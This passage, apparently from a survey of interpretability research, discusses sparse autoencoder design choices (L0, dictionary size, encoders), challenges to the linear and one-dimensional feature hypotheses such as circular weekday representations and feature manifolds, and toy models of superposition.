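ReLU can remove the small values only by also reducing the large ones. The other rules avoid this. A Gated SAE whose two calculations share their directions is mathematically a kind of JumpReLU SAE.

On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs at any given sparsity and at least as well as TopK SAEs. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and these latents tended to be harder to interpret. But they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000 latents.

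### The number of active latents

Researchers making comparisons like these plot reconstruction error against L0 and favour the design with the lower error, treating the choice of L0 as a matter of preference. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argued that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong directions.

One experiment used artificial activations built from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, an SAE's latents became mixtures of features that tend to occur together. These mixtures had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than the true features did at the same L0 (4.88). The SAE could not use enough latents to represent every feature present, so it reduced the error by including in each latent a little of the features that usually accompany its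 main one.

Features that tend not to occur together can also get mixed in one latent, but with opposite signs. A latent for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of Harry Potter, because text about one is rarely about the other. In a smaller model with five features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8 instead of 2. Training moved the SAE away from that solution, and they also proved that this must happen when L0 is too low.

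In the 50-feature model, an L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, but many latents remained correct, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every latent. An SAE that began with too many active latents and gradually reduced them to 11 still found the features, while one that began with too few did not fully recover.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it from the overlap between decoder directions, which was lowest at the true L0 in the artificial data. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers restricted to a few latents also did best at an L0 of around 200. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, so if this estimate is right, they are too sparse. The estimate is rough because the overlap curve can be nearly flat over a wide range. The method is better at ruling out values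 that are much too low than at finding the best one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team (2024) had noticed in *Progress Update #1* that SAEs trained with a higher L0 learned better dictionaries, even when the team later used those dictionaries with few active latents.

These results also weaken the evidence for the new activation functions, TopK and JumpReLU. If L0 is too low, a researcher comparing SAEs on a plot of error against sparsity would reject one with the true features in favour of one with mixtures of them. TopK and JumpReLU show better reconstruction on such plots, but at low L0 this is weak evidence that their latents match features.

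### Dictionary size

Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, and the improvement is predictable. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to SAEs of many sizes trained on GPT-4. With 32 active latents, it gives an error of about 0.42 for a dictionary of 131,072 latents and 0.30 for one of 16.8 million, where 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation. Making the dictionary 128 times larger removes a little over a quarter of the error. Under the formula, the error at this sparsity would not fall below about 0.20, however large the dictionary. Gao and colleagues suggested that the activations might contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that a larger dictionary cannot easily capture.

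In large dictionaries, many latents can stop activating during training, and these dead latents then contribute nothing. Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Templeton and colleagues' dictionary were alive. In Gao and colleagues' own SAEs, up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no precautions. To reduce this, they set the encoder weights equal to the decoder directions at the start of training and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. With these changes, only 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest SAE were dead.

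The quality of that SAE depends on how it is measured. When the team replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. A more common measure compares the harm to GPT-4's predictions with the harm from setting the activations to zero. The same SAE scored 98.2% on this measure, but setting the activations to zero does so much harm that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

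Reconstruction error cannot identify the right dictionary size. Gao and colleagues pointed out that an SAE with unlimited latents could assign one to every possible direction and reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active latent, without explaining anything.

A dictionary that is too small has a less obvious fault, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. When an SAE has too few latents for all the features, its latents absorb parts of the missing features whenever these are correlated with the ones it has learned. In one of the paper's examples, which can be worked by hand, a child feature, f_2 = (0, 1), occurs only with its parent, f_1 = (1, 0). The activation is (1, 0) with probability 0.3, (1, 1) with probability 0.1, and zero otherwise. The SAE has one latent, whose direction has length 1 and serves as both encoder and decoder.

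1. If the latent points exactly along f_1, it reconstructs (1, 0) perfectly and misses the child feature in (1, 1), for a squared error of 1. The average error is 0.1 × 1 = 0.100.
2. If the latent points along (0.96, 0.28), its error is 1 − 0.96² = 0.078 on (1, 0) and 2 − 1.24² = 0.462 on (1, 1). The average error is 0.3 × 0.078 + 0.1 × 0.462 = 0.070.

The impure latent has the lower error. A stronger L1 penalty does not help, because the child feature never occurs without its parent, so adding some of the child to the latent doesn't make the latent active more often.

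Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. If the old latents had absorbed parts of features that the new ones represented, the old directions should shift along the new directions by more than chance. On Gemma-2-2B they found by far the most hedging in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. Hedging declined as dictionaries grew but was still present at 65,536 latents, the largest size they tried.

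A larger dictionary encourages a different fault, absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a general latent should cover. Matryoshka SAEs are an attempt to avoid this in large dictionaries. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B with a loss that sums five reconstruction errors. The first uses only the first 2,048 latents, the next uses the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary.

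Suppose a large ordinary SAE has one latent for punctuation and another for commas. It can use one fewer active latent on commas by including the punctuation direction in the comma latent and leaving the punctuation latent off. In a Matryoshka SAE, the comma latent might be number 40,000. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation without it, so the punctuation latent needs to be active on commas too.

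In a test using the first letters of words, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 at an L0 of 40, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It explained slightly less of the variation in the activations, 70% against 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues concluded that the faults of large SAEs come from short-sighted training objectives and are not fundamental.

Chanin and colleagues found, however, that nesting reduces absorption but increases hedging, because the innermost dictionary of a Matryoshka SAE is small. Weighting the levels differently in the loss improved the balance, but both faults remained. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nesting also doesn't guarantee the same useful latents in every training run.

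### Layer and training data

Researchers have usually chosen a layer by a plausible argument about where interesting features should be, as Templeton and colleagues did. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, hoping it would have many features but not yet be specialised for predicting the next token.

Public collections of SAEs have since made the choice of layer less important. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for some layers of the 27B model, covering several sites within each layer, including the outputs of its components. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). It also includes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but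 learn to predict the output of part of a network from its input instead of reconstructing an activation.

With such collections, researchers can check whether a result depends on the layer. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, used SAE codes to match items across different systems, such as a theorem in one proof-checking language and its counterpart in another. On two of their tasks, they tried 39 combinations of layer, dictionary size, sparsity and model. Their method beat the model's raw activations every time, by 0.18 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 means that the correct match always comes first. This advantage depended on giving more weight to rare latents, since SAE codes without this weighting usually did worse than raw activations.

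Researchers have studied the training data much less. The data limit what an SAE can find, since a feature that never appears in the training text cannot shape the dictionary, and one that appears rarely shapes it slowly. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) showed that, in the simplest case, the average update to a feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. For the same error, a feature active on one token in a million therefore receives, on average, a thousandth of the correction received by a feature active on one token in a thousand. Standard optimisers only partly compensate for this.

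The length and format of the training text may matter too. Gao and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens and worried that this was too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. Most of the SAEs in Lieberum and colleagues' collection were trained on activations from models without instruction tuning, with some from the instruction-tuned 9B model for comparison. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) used an SAE trained on the base version of GPT-4o and then fine-tuned on conversations. The researchers also replaced TopK with a threshold after training to calculate each latent independently, an example of how readily researchers treat these parts as interchangeable.

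### The encoder as an assumption

Lists of design choices rarely include the encoder, although every standard SAE relies on the assumption that one quick calculation can find a good code. The encoder is amortised, meaning that it learns one general rule during training instead of searching separately for each activation's code. This rule can leave a latent off even when its feature is present and the dictionary contains the right direction, as in the toy example with three latents. A researcher who looks only at the code could then wrongly conclude that the SAE never found the feature.

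Vafaii and colleagues explain the weakness with the example of a wet lawn, which rain or a sprinkler could have caused. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely, and the sprinkler becomes less likely because rain already accounts for the lawn. How much the roof should count against the sprinkler depends on how wet the lawn is. But an ordinary encoder calculates each latent from one weighted sum of the inputs, which gives the roof the same weight however wet the lawn is. Vafaii and colleagues proved that, in a standard statistical model with overlapping directions, no encoder of this kind can give the exact probability that a feature is present. Their proof covers ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, and BatchTopK SAEs once they use a fixed threshold. It doesn't cover TopK SAEs, in which the values of all the other latents affect whether a given latent is active.

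To compare the dictionaries of trained SAEs without the effect of their encoders, Google DeepMind's team discarded the encoders and searched for a good code for each activation. Vitória Barin-Pacela and colleagues made the same replacement in controlled experiments in 2026 and found that it was not enough to recover the missing features, because the main problem was the dictionary itself.

Vafaii and colleagues changed both parts. Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder. It adjusts the code over several rounds, during which latents with similar directions suppress one another, and it corrects for the slow learning of rare features. They tested it on Gemma-2-2B with 524,288 latents and 50 million tokens of training data:

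- On a test of changing one attribute of a represented item without disturbing the others, BeFOND scored 0.827. BatchTopK, the best SAE with an ordinary encoder and the same amount of data, scored 0.748.
- On classification with a single latent, its accuracy was 78.9%. The Matryoshka SAE reached 77.4%, as did a Gemma Scope SAE trained on 8 billion tokens.

The difference in classification was smaller when the classifier could use five latents. Another method that searched for its codes in several rounds, but learned its dictionary conventionally, scored 0.685 on the first test, worse than BatchTopK. So replacing the encoder can't explain the improvement alone. The repeated rounds also mean that BeFOND takes more compute to run.

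Researchers have changed each of these choices in some of their work while keeping linearity, superposition and sparsity. BeFOND departs furthest from the usual picture. It models each latent as on or off, so a latent's value is a probability rather than the strength of a feature, but its decoder still adds directions. Researchers could also keep superposition without much confidence in it. In Anthropic's updates of April 2024, Tom Henighan wrote that the superposition hypothesis may very well turn out to be false. He compared it to caloric theory, the mistaken view that heat is a substance, which still led Sadi Carnot to principles of heat engines that engineers use today.

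## Linear features: addition, scaling and one-dimensionality

However an SAE enforces sparsity, it rebuilds each activation by adding up directions. It can describe a network well only if the network's own features combine in a similar way, which is why linearity has the firmest place in the hard core. But "linear" has meant several things. Elhage and colleagues called a representation linear if its features "correspond to directions in activation space", and this short definition contains three claims:

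- Features add. When several are present, the activation is the sum of the vectors they contribute.
- Intensity is length. A feature that is present more strongly contributes a longer vector in the same direction.
- Each feature has a single direction.

Addition and scaling together make up mathematical linearity. If a passage is in French and about cooking, addition means its activation contains a French vector plus a cooking vector. Scaling means more obviously French text has a longer French vector. One-dimensionality rules out a "day of the week" feature that points one way for Monday and another way for Tuesday. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats as a separate question whether the network can recover its features with a linear calculation.

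Each claim also has a weak version, that it holds for many features, and a strong version, that it holds for all of them. Successful probes and steering experiments support the weak versions one concept at a time, but no number of them can establish a strong version, which a single good counterexample would refute. As with recovery, exploring a network requires only the weak versions, while listing all its features requires something close to the strong ones.

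### Features that need more than one dimension

The best-known challenge to one-dimensionality came from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They first had to say what would count as a counterexample, because anyone can describe a flat arrangement of points with two one-dimensional features, its horizontal and vertical coordinates. Their definition asks whether a split of this kind is natural. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes divides it into parts a and b that meet one of two conditions:

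1. The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
2. The feature is a mixture of two distributions that don't overlap, and in one of them b is always zero. Dog breeds might be an example, if each breed has its own direction and only one is present at a time.

If no rotation and shift meets either condition, the feature is irreducible. Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close they come. The first score is the least information that a gives about b under any rotation, and the second is the largest share of points that fit inside a thin straight band. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second.

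The days of the week show why an SAE can hide such a feature. Suppose the network places them evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and each later day about 51.4 degrees further round. The two coordinates are dependent, since if the horizontal one is 0.62, the vertical one must be 0.78 or −0.78. Latents can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least three directions to reach every part of the plane. The table compares a dictionary of three latents, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, to one with a latent for each day.

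| Day | Position | Code with three latents | Code with seven latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 1 on the Monday latent |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 1.07, 0.90, 0 | 1 on the Tuesday latent |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | 0.34, 1.13, 0 | 1 on the Wednesday latent |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | 0, 1.15, 0.65 | 1 on the Thursday latent |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | 0, 0.65, 1.15 | 1 on the Friday latent |
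| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | 0.34, 0, 1.13 | 1 on the Saturday latent |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | 1.07, 0, 0.90 | 1 on the Sunday latent |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every day of the week perfectly. The three-latent dictionary has an average L0 of 1.86 and an average L1 of 1.64, while the seven-latent one has 1 for both, so a sparsity penalty favours seven latents for a two-dimensional structure. If the SAE may use only one latent per token, the three-latent dictionary reconstructs only Monday correctly.

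Each of the seven latents is easy to interpret, but reading all seven would tell someone nothing about the order of the week. The order appears only in the decoder directions, where the cosine similarity is 0.62 between neighbouring days and −0.90 between days three apart. We should therefore expect readable latents whether or not the underlying feature is one-dimensional, so they are poor evidence that it is.

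Engels and colleagues used the decoder directions to look for such structures. They grouped latents with similar directions and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, they found days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, had circles for days and months. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores. They found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret and did not know why. They may have missed some, or there may not be many.

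### Changing the day on the circle

A circle in the activations might be a by-product that the network never uses. GPT-2 is a warning here: it has the circles, but when Engels and colleagues gave it problems like "Two days from Monday is", it solved only 8 of 49, and only 10 of 144 similar problems about months. Mistral 7B solved 31 and 125, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. They tested whether these two models used their circles by changing a day and observing the answer:

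1. They took activations at the word for the day and reduced them to the five directions in which they varied most.
2. They fitted a linear map from those five numbers to a circle on which each day has its own angle.
3. To turn Monday into Thursday, they moved the point on the circle to Thursday's position and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts.
4. They let the model finish and checked whether its preferred answer had moved from Wednesday to Saturday.

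In the early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about Thursday. It usually worked better than replacing just the five directions. In later layers it had little effect, because the model had already copied the day to the prompt's final token.

Engels and colleagues measured each intervention by the model's score for the old answer minus its score for the new one, so lower is better. At layer 8 of Mistral, the SAE's plane reached −2.01, nearly as good as the −2.58 for a circle fitted directly. When they reused both at layer 6, the SAE's plane reached −2.32, while the fitted circle had almost no effect, at 0.03. So although the SAE had split the feature into pieces, the plane those pieces spanned was more robust than the fitted circle.

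They also moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle that no real day occupies. Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle, which they took as a sign that the model treats the circle as one two-dimensional object. But a network that compared the point with seven separate directions and chose the best match would respond to the angle in the same way. The interventions show that the plane contains enough information to determine the answer, but they show less about the form in which the model uses that information. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) interprets them in this more limited way.

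### Olah's reply

Chris Olah responded to an early version of this work in Anthropic's July 2024 updates. He admitted that the 2022 definition had confused one-dimensionality with mathematical linearity, and he considered mathematical linearity much more fundamental. He thought that if some features have several dimensions, most interpretability work could continue with little change and might even get easier. But if features are not mathematically linear, "it's back to the drawing board", and researchers would have to reconsider even how to think about a network's weights.

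Olah's definition allows circles, but only if moving along a ray from the origin makes the same meaning stronger or weaker, so that a change of meaning requires a change of angle. The circles in GPT-2 fit this description. The direction of greatest variation in each group corresponds to intensity and appears as the radius of the circle, so Engels and colleagues suggested that the whole structure is best thought of as a cone.

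Olah's reply can be read as clarifying the hard core or as retreating to a smaller one. In favour of clarification, Elhage and colleagues had promised an appendix on multi-dimensional features in 2022, although they never published it. The existing evidence for linear features also supports the revised definition. Probing for a property, or adding a vector to change behaviour, tests whether one chosen meaning behaves linearly, and on a circle that meaning still has its own ray. The revised definition is also falsifiable, since it rules out any feature whose length means something other than strength. Engels and colleagues accepted that their circles are linear in Olah's sense. They regard their own version of the superposition hypothesis, in which activations are sums of irreducible low-dimensional features, as stricter than the original.

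The argument that the revised definition is a retreat starts from the SAE, in which each latent has one direction and one activation value. When features were defined as single directions, a perfect dictionary had one latent per feature. A circle contains infinitely many rays, and Olah acknowledged that none of them is privileged, so there is no right number of latents for a circular feature. Anyone hoping to list every feature in a network therefore no longer knows what to count as one item. The revision also looks like a retreat because it came after the finding that would have contradicted the published definition.

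The clarification seems genuine as a claim about networks, because researchers had allowed for multi-dimensional features before anyone found the circles. Dropping one-dimensionality is a bigger problem for SAEs than Olah suggested. It doesn't change the decoder's arithmetic, but it removes the simplest account of what it would mean for a latent to match a feature.

### Features stored by size

A candidate for the discovery that Olah had said would be serious appeared the next month. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. Such networks read one symbol at a time and store all information about earlier symbols in a single vector, the hidden state. Larger networks stored each position in the sequence in its own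 set of dimensions. The smallest ones stored all the positions in the same dimensions at different magnitudes, which Csordás and colleagues compared to the layers of an onion.

A toy version has two symbols, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and multiplies the first symbol by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence A, B, A becomes

1 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1).

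To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the dominant symbol, A, and subtracts (1, 0). This leaves (0.01, 0.1), so the next symbol is B. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), so the last symbol is A. This last symbol becomes readable only after the network has subtracted the others.

To check whether the trained networks did this, Csordás and colleagues tried to replace stored symbols without disturbing the others. They compared three hypotheses: each position has its own dimensions, each pair of neighbouring symbols has its own dimensions, or magnitude encodes position. To test the first, they replaced about half of the symbols at once; to test each of the others, they replaced a single symbol. The table gives the share of attempts in which the network then produced the intended sequence.

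| Size of hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dimensions for positions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Separate dimensions for pairs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Position as size | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The two smallest networks repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly, so they must have stored the symbols, and only the third hypothesis explains how. Csordás and colleagues attribute the networks' use of size to store position to a lack of space. With 30 symbols and nine positions, a separate direction for each combination would require 270 directions in a network with only 64 dimensions, whereas storing position by size requires only 30. Probes designed to read the whole sequence from the hidden state at once failed, even when they were nonlinear, but a probe that removed symbols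 one by one was almost perfect.

These networks violate scaling, because making the vector for A longer moves A to an earlier place in the sequence rather than making A more present. Addition still holds, at least in the simplified picture, because the hidden state is a sum of one vector per symbol. (In the trained networks, each entry of the hidden state shrinks at its own rate.) An SAE could therefore reconstruct the toy activation perfectly with one latent for A, at 1.01, and one for B, at 0.1. Its reconstruction error would not reveal that 1.01 represents two separate appearances of A.

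The result contradicts the strong version of mathematical linearity for neural networks in general, but it is limited evidence about language models. The networks were tiny, and those with 512 dimensions or more had separate dimensions for each position. The onion arrangement suits a sequence that the network recalls in a fixed order, and Csordás and colleagues acknowledged that it can't serve as general storage. They did not test transformers, the networks behind current language models, though they suspected that the need to fit many features into few dimensions could produce something similar there.

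Defenders of linearity can also limit how much the small recurrent networks count against it without making an ad hoc excuse. Elhage and colleagues argued for linearity from what a network can read in a single step, but these networks had several steps, one for each symbol they produced.

Coordinates may be a more widespread exception. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict where one American city lies relative to another, such as north-west. It learned one direction for each of the two coordinates. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only those directions, and to 22% when they removed them. Doubling a city's vector along one of these directions changes the location it represents rather than making a feature stronger. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had earlier found that language models also encode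 latitude and longitude along directions.

Scaling works for longitude if we treat the feature as "how far west" and longitude as its intensity. The same approach doesn't work for a network that stores the cosine of an angle, because twice a cosine may not be the cosine of any angle. Prieto and colleagues concluded that features like these could conflict with mathematical linearity or be exceptions to it.

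### What the circles are made of

Prieto and colleagues also found that a circle can form without any two-dimensional feature. They trained an autoencoder to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages from a 10,000-word vocabulary into 1,000 dimensions. Every word was a one-dimensional feature by construction, yet the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. To fit the words into fewer dimensions, the autoencoder gave similar directions to words that occur together, and January appears with December and February more often than with August. A linear decoder could still recover the individual months almost perfectly. When the autoencoder had enough dimensions, the months became orthogonal and the circle disappeared.

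This undercuts the argument from circles to multi-dimensional features without contradicting its conclusion. Olah had suggested that finding "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would be some evidence of a continuous feature rather than a set of separate ones. Engels and colleagues tried something similar in Mistral with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and found that the activations did shift towards the neighbouring day.

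*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) reports the opposite. The activations formed seven clusters with empty space between them, and different contexts moved the clusters as a whole without turning them round the ring. When the researchers moved an activation along the ring, the model's behaviour changed in steps.

Discreteness also matters for Engels and colleagues' own definition. On a continuous ring, the share of points inside a thin straight band falls towards zero as the band gets thinner. With seven exact points, that share can't fall below two sevenths, because a line can be drawn through any two points. Seven separate clusters therefore look more like a mixture than a smooth ring does, and so more like a reducible feature.

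Some researchers still build on one-dimensional features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assumed that every feature has one direction and tested the consequences. One prediction is that many latents in a small SAE reappear in every larger one, and about 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents did. This fits their assumption but doesn't rule out circular features, since a latent for one point on a circle, such as Monday, could reappear too.

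Their assumption requires that no small set of feature directions cancel out in a weighted sum. Any three directions in a plane can cancel this way if negative weights are allowed. The seven weekday features can therefore meet the requirement only if they extend beyond the plane of the circle, so it matters whether the circle is the whole structure or just its most visible part. Olah had warned that apparent noise around a neat shape may be essential to it.

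The night sky is a better candidate for a continuous feature than the days of the week, because it has no natural set of separate values. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for a map of it in open models with around 100 billion parameters and found one in most of them. The map accounted for up to 65–85% of the variation in the positions of held-out objects, with a median error as low as 12 to 21 degrees. They also checked that a flat map could not explain the result. They believe this is the first known curved, irreducible, higher-dimensional feature. It is strong evidence against universal one-dimensionality, though being able to decode the map does not show that the model uses it.

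### SAEs on curved features

Researchers call curved structures of this kind feature manifolds. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, a study led by the interpretability company Goodfire, asked what happens when an SAE meets one. They modelled an activation as a sum of points, one from each manifold that is present:

x = m_1 + m_2 + …

If every manifold is a ray, this is the original hypothesis. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) generalises that hypothesis in much the same way, to sums of nearly orthogonal manifolds, only some of which are rays.

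These formulations keep addition and drop one-dimensionality, as Olah had recommended, but Bhalla and colleagues' version does not require scaling either. A manifold in their model need not shrink towards zero as the feature gets weaker. Olah had explicitly placed scaling, unlike one-dimensionality, in the core. Addition alone is a very weak claim. If manifolds could have any shape and size, one could call the whole cloud of activations a single manifold, and the equation would be true of every network. The model makes a stronger claim because it requires many low-dimensional manifolds, with only a few present at once. Bhalla and colleagues adopted it as a case they could analyse exactly and did not claim that real networks satisfy it.

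An SAE can represent a manifold in three ways, which Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes in plainer terms:

- In shattering, different latents cover different parts of the manifold, with almost no overlap. The dictionary with seven weekday latents is an example.
- In compact capture, one small group of latents is active everywhere on the manifold, and their relative strengths give the position, like coordinates.
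- In dilution, a larger number of latents cover overlapping regions, and no small group is enough.

Bhalla and colleagues first used artificial activations, built from 48 known shapes such as circles, spheres and Möbius strips, and varied the number of active latents. The SAE captured the shapes most compactly with about four active latents. It shattered them with fewer and diluted them with many more.

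They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, including L1, TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs, and examined concepts such as colours, temperatures and years. None achieved compact capture. As they added latents to the reconstruction of each manifold, it kept improving well past the number of latents that the manifold's dimensions should require, which is dilution. Most SAEs represented years with some latents that responded to the final digit, and so became active once a decade, and others that carried information about the decade. For temperature, one latent responded to cold weather and another to extreme heat.

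Since all five designs behaved this way, a better penalty or activation function may not fix the problem. Bhalla and colleagues attribute it to using latents with one direction each to represent curved features. The SAEs they analysed still explained more than 85% of the variation in the activations, so they largely preserved the information about the manifolds, but divided it among latents that make little sense separately.

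Latents that each capture part of a manifold can be grouped back together, but not reliably. Engels and colleagues had grouped latents by the similarity of their directions, but this failed to separate the groups for colours, days and temperatures in Llama. Bhalla and colleagues did better by looking at which latents tend to be active together and which exclude one another. They recovered several known manifolds and found a new one, for the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. They describe the method as a workaround until someone designs a replacement for the SAE whose basic units are manifolds.

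## Superposition: more features than dimensions

SAEs have many more latents than the activation has dimensions because their designers expect superposition. If features are directions that add, a layer with n dimensions has room for only n of them at right angles. A layer can represent more features if their directions overlap, but then reading one feature along its direction also picks up part of every other active feature that overlaps it, which is called interference.

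*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* takes its definition of superposition from Prieto and colleagues, who require that feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can still read each feature to within a chosen error. The first condition excludes a case that resembles superposition, in which features share neurons but don't interfere. For example, if two features each lie on their own neuron and both directions are rotated together by 45 degrees, each neuron then responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles.

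### Three features in a plane

The plane has room for two directions at right angles, but it can hold three features at 120 degrees to one another:

w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (−0.5, 0.87), w_3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

A neuron in the next layer could read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction, then applying ReLU. The dot product of any two different feature directions is −0.5.

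| Active features, each at strength 1 | Activation | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, ReLU removes the interference and the readout is exact. With two active, the readout picks out the right pair but halves their strengths. With all three equally active, their directions cancel, and no decoder could distinguish this activation from one with no active features.

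Sparsity determines whether the arrangement is worthwhile. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. The squared error is 0 when one feature is present, 0.5 when two are, and 3 when all three are, so the average is

0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and always read the third as absent, for an average error of p. At p = 0.5, sharing is slightly worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.5, but its error is six times smaller at p = 0.1 and 66 times smaller at p = 0.01. Sharing works better for rare features because it causes errors only when they appear together, which they seldom do, while a dropped feature causes an error every time it appears.

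### What the toy models showed

Elhage and colleagues investigated whether training would find such arrangements. Their toy network compresses a list of feature values f into fewer dimensions and then tries to reproduce it:

h = W f

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and the network uses the same direction to read the feature back. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Its importance is the weight on its squared error in the loss. Because the researchers defined the features themselves, they could check which ones the network represented and how much their directions overlapped.

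In one experiment, the network had five dimensions for 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. A version without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always present. As the features became sparser, it represented more than five, with the less important ones sharing dimensions first. They initially shared in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions, then formed more complicated shapes as sparsity increased further.

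A feature could therefore get its own dimension, share one, or get none. The change between these outcomes was abrupt. For two features in one dimension, Elhage and colleagues calculated the loss of each arrangement and found that the best one switches at a sharp boundary. In larger networks with equally important features, they found triangles like the one above, as well as tetrahedra and pentagons. They thought there was a good chance that this neat geometry was partly specific to the toy model.

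Researchers have since proved some of these results for simplified networks. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Adam Scherlis and colleagues worked out the best way for a quadratic model to allocate dimensions to features. The most important features get their own dimensions, the least important get none, and those in between can share. Sharing helps only if a feature's kurtosis, its average fourth power divided by the square of its average second power, is more than 3. For a feature that is +1 or −1 with total probability p, and otherwise zero, the kurtosis is p/p² = 1/p, so sharing requires p to be less than a third.

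Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved how much a network with d dimensions can reduce its error compared with always outputting zeros. Without superposition, the reduction is at most about pd. Superposition doesn't raise this limit if the readout is linear, however the directions overlap. If the readout cubes each reading, the reduction can reach about pd³ for very sparse features, which is a hundred times larger than pd when d is ten. Cubing helps because it shrinks interference much more than signal. For example, a reading of 0.3 becomes 0.027, while a reading of 1 stays at 1.

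The proof uses powers such as the cube in place of ReLU and assumes equally important features. Its upper and lower bounds agree only when p is below about 1/d³. It confirms that superposition needs both sparsity and a nonlinear readout, but it does not cover the tetrahedra and pentagons.

### Compressed sensing

Mathematicians had already studied a very similar problem, called compressed sensing. Suppose someone takes 50 measurements, each a different weighted sum of the same 1,000 unknown numbers. Infinitely many lists of 1,000 numbers fit these measurements, but if only five of the unknown numbers are nonzero, normally just one list that sparse fits. In a neural network, the unknown numbers are the strengths of the features, and the measurements are the entries of the activation vector.

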